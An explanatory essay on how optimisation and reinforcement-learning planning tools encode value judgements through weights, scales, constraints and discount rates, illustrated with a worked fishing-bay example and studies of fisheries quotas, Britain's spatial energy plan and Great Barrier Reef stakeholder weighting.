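# Whose trade-offs do AI planning tools encode? Value weights in fisheries, energy and land use

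## What does it mean to optimise a public resource?

Mathematical optimisation is a method for finding which of many possible decisions scores best against a stated goal. Governments apply it to resources that the public owns or depends on, using it to help set fishing quotas, choose sites for wind farms and power stations, and divide land between farming, building and nature. These problems have far more possible answers than anyone could compare by hand. A planner who splits a bay into 100 squares and marks each one open or closed to fishing has about 10³⁰ possible maps to choose from, and software can search them for the one with the highest profit or the most protected habitat.

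Companies use the same mathematics to route lorries and manage stock. Optimising a public resource is harder because the people who depend on it want different things from it. A fishing crew and a birdwatcher can agree on every measurement of the bay and still disagree about which map is best. The software cannot settle that disagreement, so somebody has to specify what counts as better. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) therefore warn in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that optimising a decision does not in itself make it legitimate. Whoever sets the goal can choose a narrow one, as when an advertiser on social media optimises for user engagement and society gains nothing from it.

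### The parts of the problem

An optimisation problem starts from its decision variables, the quantities the decision-maker can set. In the bay these might be whether each square is open or closed and how many tonnes of fish boats may land. An objective is something a plan should achieve, such as profit or habitat, stated so that people can tell whether one plan achieves more of it than another.

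Computers need measurements, so the modeller picks an indicator to represent each objective. For habitat, it might be "square kilometres closed to trawling", which counts bare sand and seagrass equally. Fisheries managers use the term in much the same way. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies* (2019) lists indicators of the fishery's status and the fish population's health among the basic elements of a harvest strategy, an agreed scheme for managing a fishery. Managers compare each indicator with a reference point, then use a rule fixed in advance to set a catch limit or a size limit based on the result.

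A constraint is a condition that every plan must meet, even if meeting it worsens the plan's results on the objectives. Some constraints describe physical or financial limits, such as a budget or the capacity of a power line. Others set a minimum ethical or social standard, and Laufer and colleagues call these values-driven constraints. If a modeller treats habitat as an objective, it can be traded against profit. Requiring "at least 50 km²" of habitat as a constraint instead excludes every plan below that line before the search begins.

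Let *x* be a complete plan, *X* the set of plans that satisfy every constraint, and *f*(*x*) a plan's score. The task is to find the *x* in *X* with the largest *f*(*x*). With one objective, *f* can be its indicator. With several, the modeller usually converts the indicators to a common range, multiplies each by a weight, a number that represents its importance, and adds the results.

Suppose now that a search has left the authority in charge of the bay with three possible plans.

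| Plan | Profit | Habitat protected |
|---|---|---|
| A | £100m | 20 km² |
| B | £80m | 50 km² |
| C | £40m | 80 km² |

All three plans are Pareto-optimal, which means that no available plan does better than any of them on one objective without doing worse on another. The authority can use this test to discard a fourth plan with £70m of profit and 40 km² of habitat, because B beats it on both counts. But the test can't rank A, B and C. Moving from A to B gives up £20m of profit for 30 km² of extra habitat, and moving from B to C gives up another £40m for the same gain. A better survey of the seabed might correct those figures, but the authority would still have to decide whether the habitat is worth the money.

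### The software

Linear programming is the oldest of the tools in use. It applies where every relationship is proportional, so that twice as many turbines cost twice as much and generate twice as much power. It came to prominence during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union used it on problems ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces. As Laufer and colleagues point out, "programming" then meant logistical planning, not writing computer code. Integer programming extends the method to decisions that come in whole units, such as whether to build a power station. A solver can find the best plan for a linear program and prove that it is the best. Integer programs can take much longer to solve, so modellers often simplify them or accept a plan close to the optimum.

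Public bodies use these conventional methods. National energy models are commonly linear or integer programs that search for the cheapest mix of plant able to meet demand. Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), an independent public corporation, is now preparing the country's first plan for where electricity and hydrogen generation and storage should go. The plan combines an economic model with a separate assessment of which areas suit each technology, according to NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan Methodology* (2025).

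Conservation planners have their own conventional tools, of which Marxan and Zonation are the best known. Both use a map of species and costs to identify which places to protect first. Fisheries bodies are interested in them too. The South Pacific's regional fisheries organisation decided to replace its interim protection for fragile seabed life with a better system of open and closed areas, and Rowden, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) tested Zonation as a way to design it in *Examining the utility of a decision-support tool to develop spatial management options*.

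Evolutionary search imitates breeding. The program generates a batch of plans, scores them, keeps the better ones, alters them at random and repeats. It can handle relationships too complex for a linear program, but it doesn't guarantee that the final plan is the best one. *A multi-objective optimization framework for sustainable transitions* (Hasan, Cao Pinna and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to spread a limited budget over 100 policies that help or harm 30 social and environmental targets. The program adds the targets into one weighted score. The researchers drew both the weights and the policies' effects from random distributions, rather than from a government's priorities or measurements, because they wanted to study how such systems behave in general. They describe the result as a first step towards a tool for policymakers.

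Language models are used at an earlier stage. An analyst can describe a planning problem in ordinary English, and the model will write the objective, the constraints and the code, which a conventional solver then runs. Researchers are testing how well this works. It is hard to establish how many planning offices already do this, because an analyst can use a coding assistant without mentioning it in the published method.

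### Reinforcement learning, proposed and in use

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most of a specified reward. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with a fishery. The program sets a quota, a simulated fish population responds, and the program receives the remaining stock and the catch. Its reward function, the formula that scores each outcome, is the catch. Over many simulated seasons, the program arrives at a policy, a rule that gives a quota for any size of stock. Officials could then look up the quota for the stock they estimate. The method suits problems in which this year's decision changes next year's options, but the result depends heavily on the reward, and a reward based only on the catch gives no credit for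 leaving the seabed undisturbed.

In 2022 Chapman and colleagues called such decision-making in environmental matters "primarily a proposed, rather than implemented, idea". For fisheries, energy planning and land planning, the published record as of late 2026 still supports that description. Reinforcement learning is already in use elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several deployments, including a learned policy that decides how much stock to order for more than 100,000 products on the shopping site Tmall. But the survey found that field uses are rare outside games, robotics and language models, and its cases come from commerce and engineering: video recommendation, advertising auctions, taxi dispatch and building control. None of them sets a fishing quota or produces a national energy plan or land-use map. This is modest evidence on its own, because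 the survey also found that few deployments are adequately documented, and it could have missed a trial inside a ministry.

The objective chosen for a fishery can affect even which data are worth collecting. The standard approach to managing catches is still a simple rule that ties the permitted catch to the estimated mass of fish, as Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) observe in a paper that uses reinforcement learning to look for better rules. The Quantitative Fisheries Center's *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, from the same research project, reports that knowing the average weight of the fish improved the rule when the aim was trophy fishing, but not when the aim was the largest yield.

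The most developed system in conservation is CAPTAIN, which trains a program to pick areas for protection step by step as species and the climate change. Guevara, Rowden and Silvestro (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Assist Marine Spatial Planning*, applied it to the seas around New Zealand as a proof of concept. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, used a new version to choose up to 17,000 grid cells to protect in the same waters, with data on 583 marine species. With no protection, their simulation ended with 72 species endangered or critically endangered, compared with 6 when the chosen cells were protected.

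Most of that gain comes from choosing cells in smaller steps, not from the new training method. CAPTAIN was originally trained by a form of evolutionary search, in which 32 slightly altered copies of the program run through the whole task and the next version is moved towards the better scorers. Quintero Ossa and colleagues replaced this with an algorithm that gives credit to individual decisions, and they also had the program choose 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000. When the old method used equally small steps, it protected species at least as well as the new one. The new method took less computing time, about 19 hours against 58.

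All of these figures are projections from a model whose steps don't correspond to particular years. The paper describes a "deployment gap" and notes that turning a recommended map into protected areas involves legal and political processes that the model leaves out. *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, by Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, identifies another gap, which is that CAPTAIN does not yet have an effective way to take in the knowledge and preferences of local people. It proposes a method for doing so that has yet to be validated in real life. Several of these researchers built the system and would have every reason to report an official use if there were one.

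### Who takes part, and who decides

Talk of "the optimal plan" tends to hide who shapes the plan and whom it affects. A commissioning authority asks for the plan and sets its terms. A modeller, who may be an official, a consultant or an academic, turns the request into variables, indicators and constraints. Stakeholders are the people and organisations recognised in the process as having an interest in the outcome. The plan will also affect people whom nobody consults. In the bay, the fishing companies and a conservation charity would probably be consulted, but the deckhands might not be, and the people who will live there in forty years certainly will not be.

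The British energy plan involves the same roles. The UK, Scottish and Welsh governments commissioned it in October 2024, and NESO does the modelling. Stakeholders had five weeks to comment on the draft methodology, and NESO received 137 responses from governments, network companies, interest groups and members of the public. The finished plan will affect bills and landscapes across the country, so most of the people affected will have had no part in that consultation, although NESO also intends to run opinion surveys and focus groups later. The roles can overlap. NESO chairs the committee that must approve changes to NESO's own method, which also includes members from the three governments and the energy regulator, Ofgem. The committee has since approved a batch of changes, set out in NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan Methodology addendum* (2026).

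In law, the modeller in these cases advises and somebody else decides. Under the 2025 methodology, NESO draws up four to six "pathway options", Scottish and Welsh ministers give their views, and the UK Energy Secretary picks one option. The final plan is due in autumn 2027, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2026). Similarly, in American fisheries, regional councils develop the management plans and the Secretary of Commerce has discretion over whether to approve them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils*. Quintero Ossa and colleagues likewise intend CAPTAIN to advise human decision-makers.

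The line between advising and deciding is real, but an adviser who draws up the options has already decided which ones the decision-maker will see. Chapman and colleagues count control over the setting in which a decision is made as a form of power. Some respondents to NESO's consultation seem to have seen this, and asked to comment on the pathways before the Energy Secretary chooses among them. NESO answered that expert groups and community stakeholders would see the model's results and influence the options, but it left the formal public consultation until after one pathway has become the draft plan. In the bay, a minister briefed only on plans A and B will not choose C, and residents who first hear of the matter when B is the draft will spend the consultation arguing about B.

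## How does a value judgement become a number in an optimiser?

The authority in charge of the bay has three plans to choose from: £100m of profit with 20 km² of protected habitat (A), £80m with 50 km² (B) and £40m with 80 km² (C). An optimiser can choose between them only if somebody supplies a value function, a formula that turns each plan's indicators into one score. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

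*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*x*)

Each *s* is the plan's result on one indicator after scaling, and each *w* is that indicator's weight. Scaling is necessary because pounds and square kilometres can't be added together. The modeller picks a bottom and a top value for each indicator, and the scaled result is the plan's position between them, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The weights normally add up to 1.

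### Equal weights, three different winners

Suppose the authority wants to be even-handed and gives profit and habitat a weight of 0.5 each. The modeller still has to choose the two ranges. A common method is to set each range from the worst to the best result among the available plans, which here gives £40m to £100m and 20 to 80 km². Plan B is two-thirds of the way up the profit range and halfway up the habitat range, so it scores 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.583. Plans A and C are each best on one indicator and worst on the other, so they each score 0.5 and B ranks first.

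Another modeller might set the profit range from zero to £100m and the habitat range from zero to 200 km², the area of the whole bay. With the same weights, A now wins. If the profit range instead runs up to £200m, perhaps because the fishery once earned that much, and the habitat range runs from 20 to 80 km², C wins.

| Profit range | Habitat range | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Implied price of 1 km² |
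|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40m to £100m | 20 to 80 km² | 0.50 | **0.583** | 0.50 | £1m |
| £0 to £100m | 0 to 200 km² | **0.55** | 0.525 | 0.40 | £0.5m |
| £0 to £200m | 20 to 80 km² | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.60** | £3.33m |

The implied price in the last column explains the results. It is the amount of profit that one more square kilometre of habitat would offset in the score. Dividing each weight by the length of its range gives the amount that one unit adds to the score, and dividing the habitat figure by the profit figure gives the price. When habitat runs from 0 to 200 km², one square kilometre adds 0.5/200 to the score. When profit runs from £0 to £100m, £1m adds 0.5/100, which is twice as much, so a square kilometre is worth £0.5m.

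Moving from A to B costs £20m for 30 km², or about £0.67m per km². Moving from B to C costs about £1.33m per km². The optimiser therefore chooses A if the seabed is valued below £0.67m per km², C if it is valued above £1.33m, and B in between. All three modellers entered "equal weights" but valued the seabed at three different prices, because what a weight means depends on its scale.

Taking the range from the available plans makes the implied price depend on which plans are on the list, so it isn't a neutral choice. For example, a plan that closes nearly the whole bay might give no profit and 81 km² of habitat. It scores only 0.5 and nobody would choose it, but adding it to the list extends the profit range down to zero. This raises the implied price to £1.64m, and C overtakes B.

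Even a modeller who keeps the ranges fixed may find it hard to predict what a change in weights will do. With the ranges in the table's top row, B wins for every habitat weight between 0.40 and 0.57, but raising the weight from 0.57 to 0.58 costs the fishery £40m. Willems and Münnich (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Multivariate Optimal Sample Allocation*, discuss the same difficulty in deciding how many people to survey in each part of a population. Analysts there usually solve the problem repeatedly with different weights to see their effect. Willems and Münnich instead calculate the rate of exchange between objectives at the chosen plan, so that the person deciding can see it and adjust the weights.

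Other optimisers have this problem too. *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (2026), a paper on evolutionary search, gives an example where one candidate ranks best in the original units and worst after scaling. It warns that users who don't know about the effect are likely to get results far from what they expected.

Public planners have to choose a scale for each objective, and they do it in different ways. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) balances shorter journeys to school against demographic integration. The team ran the optimiser on each objective alone to measure how much progress was achievable, then used the results to set the scales. This gives roughly equal weight to the largest achievable reduction in travel and the largest achievable gain in integration. The convention is reasonable, though a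 parent who cared far more about one objective than the other would not call it neutral.

Some tools have no visible weights. *From Accessibility to Allocation* (2026) describes an optimiser for land use and building density that recommends the plan closest to an imaginary one with the best result on every objective. It measures closeness after scaling each objective over its range. In the bay, that procedure would pick B, just as equal weights did. The researchers also chose to break ties by putting the construction targets ahead of the land-use targets.

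### Importance or exchange rate?

Most people asked for a weight will give a number for how much something matters. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show that a weighted sum can't use the number that way. They write about the indexes that international organisations use to rank countries, but the same algebra applies to a weighted sum in an optimiser. If a country loses one unit of one indicator, the amount it must gain of another to keep the same total score is always the ratio of the two weights. The weights are therefore exchange rates, even if the person who supplied them meant them as measures of importance.

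In one example, a country has a million people, and one percentage point of protected species is worth €100m of national income. If the index uses income per head instead, the same trade-off becomes one percentage point for €100. The ratio of the species weight to the income weight must then fall from 100 million to 100, even though the value judgement hasn't changed. Expressing each country's income as a percentage of the highest country's doesn't remove the problem, because €100m is 0.1% of the largest national income in the example, while €100 is 0.31% of the largest income per head.

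Stagl's *Valuation for Sustainable Development* (2004) calls the two meanings "scaling factors" and "coefficients of importance". Modellers easily mix them up, and *OptArgus* (2026) lists the confusion among the errors to check for when a language model writes the optimisation problem. It is safer to ask the authority how many pounds it would give up for another square kilometre. Munda and Nardo accept that this question is much harder to answer, and think that is probably why people keep giving importance scores.

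If people do want their weights to mean importance, Munda and Nardo argue, the modeller should drop the weighted sum and compare plans in pairs. In a simple version, each plan in a pair gets the weights of the objectives on which it does better, and the plan with the higher total wins. Only the order of the plans on each objective counts, so neither the units nor the size of the differences matters. An advantage of £1 counts as much as one of £50m. With only two objectives, the heavier one decides every comparison, so a weight of 0.51 on profit selects A and 0.51 on habitat selects C. With three or more, two lighter objectives can together outweigh a heavier one, but the results can also form a cycle in which each plan loses to another.

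Cost-benefit analysis instead prices habitat by what people pay, or say they would pay, for it. This has an advantage over a vote because people can show how strongly they want something. Munda (2017), in *On the use of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, objects that what people are willing to pay depends on what they have. A rich visitor may offer more to keep a beach than a deckhand could offer to keep a job. Analysts can give extra weight to poorer people's pounds, but they have to choose that weight. Munda argues that adding the pounds up unadjusted treats the present distribution of income as the best one. Analysis can make the price better informed, but the price still depends on a judgement about how much each person's money should count.

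That is one reason weighting objectives also means weighting people. Munda (2002), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, makes this a basic assumption of his method for public decisions. In the bay, a higher price for habitat shifts the choice from the crew's plan towards the birdwatcher's, even if the authority thinks it is only comparing fish with seagrass.

### A plan that no weights can select

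Another plan, D, has £60m of profit and 60 km² of habitat. It is Pareto-optimal, because every other plan has either less profit or less habitat. But no weighted sum will select it, because no price per square kilometre makes D beat both B and C. D has £20m less profit than B and 10 km² more habitat, so it beats B only if a square kilometre is worth more than £2m. It has £20m more profit than C and 20 km² less habitat, so it beats C only if a square kilometre is worth less than £1m.

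On a graph of profit against habitat, D lies inside the straight line from B to C, and a weighted sum can only pick plans on the outer edge. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, calls plans like D "unsupported" and explains that they arise when the choices are discrete. If the authority could blend its plans freely, two-thirds of B and one-third of C would give about £67m and 60 km², and D would no longer be Pareto-optimal. Willems and Münnich note that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal plan under suitable conditions of that kind. But a square of the bay is either open or closed, and a power station is either built or not. In those cases, an authority that tries every possible weight may still never find a plan it would have liked.

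The **constraint method** does find D. The modeller keeps one objective and turns the rest into minimum requirements, for instance by maximising profit subject to at least 55 km² of habitat. A and B fall below that minimum, and D earns more than C. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, states that every Pareto-optimal plan is optimal under some set of limits, and that the plan's own results on the other objectives will serve as those limits. When two plans earn the same, a solver that only maximises profit may pick the one with less habitat, so the version Ceyhan describes adds a very small bonus for the other objectives.

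A weighted sum lets enough of one good make up for a lack of any other. At £1m per km², a plan with £131m of profit and no protected habitat beats plan B. Munda and Nardo give the example of an environmental index in which clean air can compensate for a loss of drinking water. Under the constraint method, no amount of profit makes up for falling below 55 km² of habitat, but habitat beyond 55 km² adds nothing to a plan's score, so a plan with £59m of profit and 79 km² of habitat would lose to plan D. Laufer and colleagues observe that the best-scoring plan therefore tends to "bump up against" its constraints. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a new building will usually include only the minimum.

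The minimum also implies a price, although nobody entered one. Raising it from 50 to 60 km² changes the winner from B to D and costs £20m, or £2m per km². Economists call the cost of tightening a constraint by one unit its shadow price. Munda makes a similar point about meeting a physical target at the lowest cost, which many people see as a way to avoid putting a value on nature. Several targets are always possible, so somebody has to judge whether a stricter one is worth the extra money.

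Modellers can combine the two approaches. *A Multiobjective Optimization Framework for Irrigation Water Allocation* (2025) maximises either farm profit or environmental performance and uses the weights to set a limit on the other. Repeating the calculation with evenly spaced weights shows the available compromises.

In **goal programming**, the authority sets a target for each objective, and the solver minimises the weighted sum of the misses. According to *Solving Inverse Problems for Steady-State Equations using A Multiple Criteria Model* (2019), the method dates from a 1955 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson and aims for an acceptable plan rather than the best one. Suppose the targets are £90m in profit and 60 km², and missing by £1m counts the same as missing by 1 km². A misses by a total of 40, B by 20, C by 50 and D by 30, so the solver picks B. If the profit target is cut to £60m,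 D meets both targets exactly.

A smaller shortfall on one goal can therefore offset a larger one on another at a fixed rate, while results beyond a target usually don't count. A variant described in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) minimises the largest shortfall, so good results on most goals can't make up for a bad failure on one. When targets are easy, either version can fail to distinguish a better plan from a worse one. With targets of £60m and 40 km², B has no shortfall, but neither does the plan with £70m and 40 km², which the authority rejected earlier because B beat it on both counts.

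**Strict priority ordering** never lets a gain on a lower-ranked objective compensate for a loss on a higher-ranked one. The solver finds the best possible result on the top objective, then uses the next objective only to break ties. With habitat first, it picks C, but it would replace C with a plan that had a fraction of a hectare more habitat and no fishing. With profit first, it picks A, and neither order can produce B or D.

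Ceyhan's tests on past orders at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway give an idea of how much putting one goal strictly first can worsen another. The tool tested, ParetoChat, uses a language model to turn a user's requests into settings for an optimiser. In one case, the user asked to minimise pickup delay and the tool put it strictly first. The total pickup delay was zero, but the delivery delay was 2,034 minutes. The user then asked for a balanced solution, and the tool switched to a weighted sum. This raised the pickup delay to 4 minutes and cut the delivery delay to 368 minutes.

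### Rewards and discount rates

In reinforcement learning, the reward function serves as the value function. In the simulated fishery described earlier, the program earned reward for its catch. A designer who also cares about the seabed can subtract an amount *p* for each square kilometre trawled, making the reward the value of the catch minus *p* times the trawled area. This *p* is an implied price on trawling, and leaving the term out sets that price at zero.

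These programs make a series of decisions, so the designer also has to specify how much next year's reward counts compared with this year's. The standard method multiplies each year's reward by a discount factor, usually just below 1, once for every year of delay. Conventional planning models do the same with an annual discount rate *r*, which reduces a benefit *t* years away to 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ of its value. A benefit 50 years away counts for 18% of its value at a rate of 3.5%, and 61% at a rate of 1%.

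Suppose closing a spawning ground costs the fishery £10m today and brings in £40m in 50 years' time. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the future benefit is worth about £7m today, so the optimiser leaves the ground open. At 1%, with the same biology, the benefit is worth about £24m and the optimiser closes the ground. A model that covers only the next 30 years leaves out the benefit whatever the discount rate.

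Munda lists the discount rate and the time horizon among the open disputes in cost-benefit analysis, and points out that the method counts only the preferences of people alive now. The usual case for some discounting is that money invested today can grow and people may be richer later. But the rate also determines how much weight the calculation gives to people living by the bay in 2076, who can't object to it. Technical convenience can play a part in such choices. Laufer and colleagues note that engineers training a machine-learning system, who have to define what counts as an error, sometimes pick a definition because it is easy to compute.

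### Judgements outside the weights

An authority could publish every weight, range and discount rate without revealing most of its value judgements. Laufer and colleagues follow an optimisation from the first model to the final decision and identify six problems that people tend to neglect.

Laufer and colleagues use the term "misspecified values" both for leaving a good out of a model and for putting it in the wrong place. The bay's formula has no term for jobs, so employing 500 deckhands instead of 50 doesn't raise a plan's score. Even when the model includes every good, the result depends on which is the objective and which is the constraint. In their example of a city's transport, private firms might maximise profit while providing an agreed level of access to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both models include access and money, but the firms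 have no reason to exceed the agreed level, while the agency aims to provide as much access as its budget allows.

The modeller also has to choose which decisions and what geographic area the model covers. A transit authority that fixes the number of carpool lanes before setting the road toll treats these as separate problems, although the toll affects how many cars arrive and therefore how useful the lanes are. Munda points out that hydrogen cars look clean in a model of one city's air, but their effect on global emissions depends on how the hydrogen is made.

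Someone must also decide whose interests the objective represents. Laufer and colleagues warn that optimisation models tend to assume a single decision-maker with a single goal. Munda worked on a dispute over extending a ski resort in the Catalan Pyrenees. People living nearby expected more tourists and income, while conservationists in Barcelona opposed the extension because the site was close to a natural park. The extension would score better in a model of the valley alone but might not in one covering all of Catalonia, and measurements of the site cannot settle which area is the right one to model.

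Even with a good objective, an optimiser can produce bad results if it uses a poor indicator. Laufer and colleagues cite an algorithm that American health services applied to about 200 million people a year to decide who should get extra care. Its designers trained it to predict patients' future costs instead of their needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the algorithm recommended too few of them for help. Random errors also matter, because an optimiser searches for high scores and some scores are high by mistake. Investors found that programs for choosing shares put too much money into those with the most overestimated returns. A conservation optimiser using a rough seabed survey would likewise favour the squares where the survey exaggerated the habitat.

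Approximation can change who gains from a plan. Modellers often let a solver stop once its plan is provably within a few per cent of the best score. With ranges of £0 to £100m and 0 to 200 km², A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.525, a gap of less than 5%. A solver with a 5% tolerance could stop at either, so £20m of the fishing companies' profit would depend on which it found first. Modellers also simplify problems by dropping awkward conditions. If the solver is allowed to blend plans that can only be adopted whole, it will show 55 km² of habitat and £73m of profit as achievable. The best real plan with that much habitat is D, which earns £60m. Laufer and colleagues want modellers to disclose such shortcuts and say how far from the optimum the answer might be.

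The last of the six problems is the use of "optimal" as a justification. Any decision can be the optimum of some model, so an official who has already settled on a plan can work backwards to a model that makes it optimal. Requiring at least 70 km² of habitat leaves only C, while requiring at least £90m of profit leaves only A. Either requirement might be a sincere judgement about what the bay or the fishery needs, but a reader can't tell from the equations alone. Similarly, Laufer and colleagues note that finding out whether somebody forgot a missing value or left it out on purpose takes evidence about the people who built the model and the decisions they made.

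## Whose priorities set fishing quotas?

A fishing quota limits the weight of fish that boats may land from a stock in a year. To set one, scientists first estimate how many fish are in the stock by fitting a model to catch records and surveys. Managers then compare the estimate with reference points, such as the stock size they are aiming for, and apply a rule fixed in advance, known as a control rule. Unlike the estimate, which can be right or wrong, the target depends on what people want from the fishery.

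### Three targets for one stock

Suppose the bay has a single stock that would weigh 10,000 tonnes if nobody fished it. In a standard textbook model, a stock of *B* tonnes grows each year by this many tonnes:

0.4 × *B* × (1 − *B*/10,000)

The stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed and when the bay is crowded. If boats catch exactly as much as the stock grows each year, it stays the same size. The largest catch they can sustain, the maximum sustainable yield, is 1,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 5,000 tonnes.

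The most profitable catch, called the maximum economic yield, is a little smaller than the maximum sustainable yield, because fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them. Suppose fish sell for £3,000 a tonne and a day at sea costs £1,200. A boat lands one tonne a day when the stock is 5,000 tonnes, and its daily catch rises and falls in proportion to the stock. An authority might also want the fishery to provide as much work for crews as it can without making a loss.

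| Aim | Stock in the sea | Yearly catch | Days at sea | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest catch | 5,000 t | 1,000 t | 1,000 | £1.8m |
| Largest profit | 6,000 t | 960 t | 800 | £1.92m |
| Most work without a loss | 2,000 t | 640 t | 1,600 | £0 |

Aiming for profit instead of catch leaves another 1,000 tonnes of fish for the seabirds and earns £120,000 more, but the crews lose 200 days' work. The biology is the same in every row, so choosing between them means deciding how much to value profit, work and wildlife.

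The European Union's reformed fisheries policy commits it to fishing every stock at its maximum sustainable yield. *To shape or to be shaped* (Sampedro, Prellezo and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-year project, carried out while the reform was under way, that asked fishers, officials, scientists and environmental groups what they wanted from the fisheries off Spain's Atlantic coast. Their objectives differed, and the researchers found it hard to rank them and build them into a model. The fishers did change the model in other ways, such as by getting the researchers to add rays and skates and showing them that fleets behaved in more complex ways than they had assumed, but the EU was already making maximum sustainable yield its objective.

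Australia treats maximum economic yield as a primary objective, according to Dowling, Dichmont and colleagues (2020) in *Optimising harvest strategies over multiple objectives and stakeholder preferences*. But they point out that the most profitable path may begin with a sharp cut in fishing. Owners would still have to pay their boats' fixed costs, and some may go out of business before profits recover.

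American law uses a broader standard. The Magnuson-Stevens Act requires managers to aim for "optimum yield", the catch with the greatest overall benefit to the nation, taking account of food, recreation and marine ecosystems. Managers start from the maximum sustainable yield "as reduced by any relevant economic, social, or ecological factor". The Act sets no formula for the reduction, so managers decide how much weight each factor gets. In the bay, 1,000 tonnes would be the ceiling, and managers could defend 960 tonnes to increase profit or 700 to protect the seabirds.

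### Testing a rule before adopting it

In management strategy evaluation, scientists test control rules on one or more simulated fisheries, called operating models, before managers adopt a rule. In each simulated year, a candidate rule sets a quota from imperfect data about the stock, boats take their catch, and the remaining fish breed, so each quota affects later ones. Scientists repeat the simulation with different assumptions about what they don't know. For Atlantic bluefin tuna, for instance, they are unsure how much two populations mix, one of them about ten times the size of the other.

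The results are a set of measurements for each rule. Suppose one rule lands 950 tonnes a year on average but closes the fishery one year in 20, while another lands 850 tonnes and closes it one year in 100. Somebody chose to count closures, and somebody must still decide whether having fewer of them is worth landing 100 tonnes less a year. Walter, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *When to conduct, and when not to conduct, management strategy evaluations*, write that scientists "should not and cannot define societal objectives for a fishery". They recommend involving stakeholders where the objectives are unclear or in conflict.

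Walter and colleagues estimate that one or two analysts can complete a desk evaluation in 2 to 12 months using existing objectives, while a full evaluation with stakeholders takes at least 6 to 36 months and several full-time staff. They recommend full evaluations mainly when a binding decision is pending, because people's time is too valuable to spend on hypothetical trade-offs. This advice is sensible, but it means that many evaluations will use objectives from an existing management plan.

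The New England Fishery Management Council's evaluation for Atlantic herring informed a real decision. Managers who consider herring in isolation would normally deal with the people who catch it. This evaluation also included bluefin tuna fishers, because tuna eat herring; lobster fishers, who use herring as bait; and non-governmental organisations. Their objectives conflict, since herring caught for bait are no longer available for tuna to eat.

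Walter and colleagues list herring among the American stocks for which an evaluation informed the choice of control rule. Deroba, one of the colleagues, also led the published study of the herring evaluation, so this is partly an insider's assessment. The tuna and lobster fishers gained a say in what the simulations measured by taking part in the evaluation, but the council and the Secretary of Commerce still decided on the rule.

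### Eight groups on the Great Barrier Reef

An evaluation of this kind can leave the weights to the unstated judgment of the people who choose the rule. Dowling and colleagues instead included them in the calculation for a line fishery that operates mostly inside the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. Its commercial crews mainly catch coral trout, which they export live to Asia. They share the reef with charter boats, recreational anglers and a small Indigenous fishery. Commercial boats have a total catch limit, while anglers have daily limits per person.

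About 20 people took part in workshops to choose the objectives. They came from a government working group of commercial, charter and recreational fishers, a conservation representative, fisheries and park managers, and scientists. They started with 75 objectives from earlier studies and settled on 22. The researchers dropped one, which was to make full use of the fish landed, because a catch limit can't affect it.

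The researchers then surveyed 110 stakeholders online, using a form of pairwise comparison to obtain the weights. The project's final report, *Developing triple bottom line harvest strategies that include all environmental aspects* (Dowling, Dichmont and colleagues, 2020), gives the average weights for eight groups. The "management" column covers only one objective, people's willingness to comply with the rules.

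| Group | Responses | Ecological | Economic | Management | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial fishers | 57 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Quota owners | 35 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Processors and buyers | 8 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Charter operators | 25 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Recreational fishers | 26 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Fishery managers | 7 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
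| Scientific advisers | 7 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Other | 9 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The responses add up to more than 110 because most people belonged to two groups, most commonly commercial fishers and quota owners. Only three responses came from conservation groups. The researchers put them under "other" with representatives of commercial and recreational fishing organisations, so no row shows separately what conservationists wanted.

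The simulation covered three categories of fish: coral trout, red-throat emperor, and all other species. For each of 25 simulated years, a conventional optimiser searched for the catch limits with the highest weighted sum of 21 indicators, each scaled from 0 to 1. It did this separately with each group's weights, producing eight candidate plans a year.

The researchers then scored every plan with each group's weights and divided the result by the score of that group's best plan. A plan that gives charter operators 90% of their best possible score therefore scores 0.9 for them. The researchers tried two rules for choosing a plan. One selected the plan with the highest average score across the groups. The other selected the plan whose lowest group score was highest, which they call the "minimum whinge".

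The highest-average rule most often selected the plans of charter operators, recreational fishers and the "other" group, while the highest-minimum rule most often selected those of quota owners, commercial fishers and processors. In the version where only the commercial limit could change, the average rule kept catches close to their recent level, and red-throat emperor stayed above 90% of its unfished weight. The minimum rule allowed a larger catch of emperor, enough to bring the stock down to its target.

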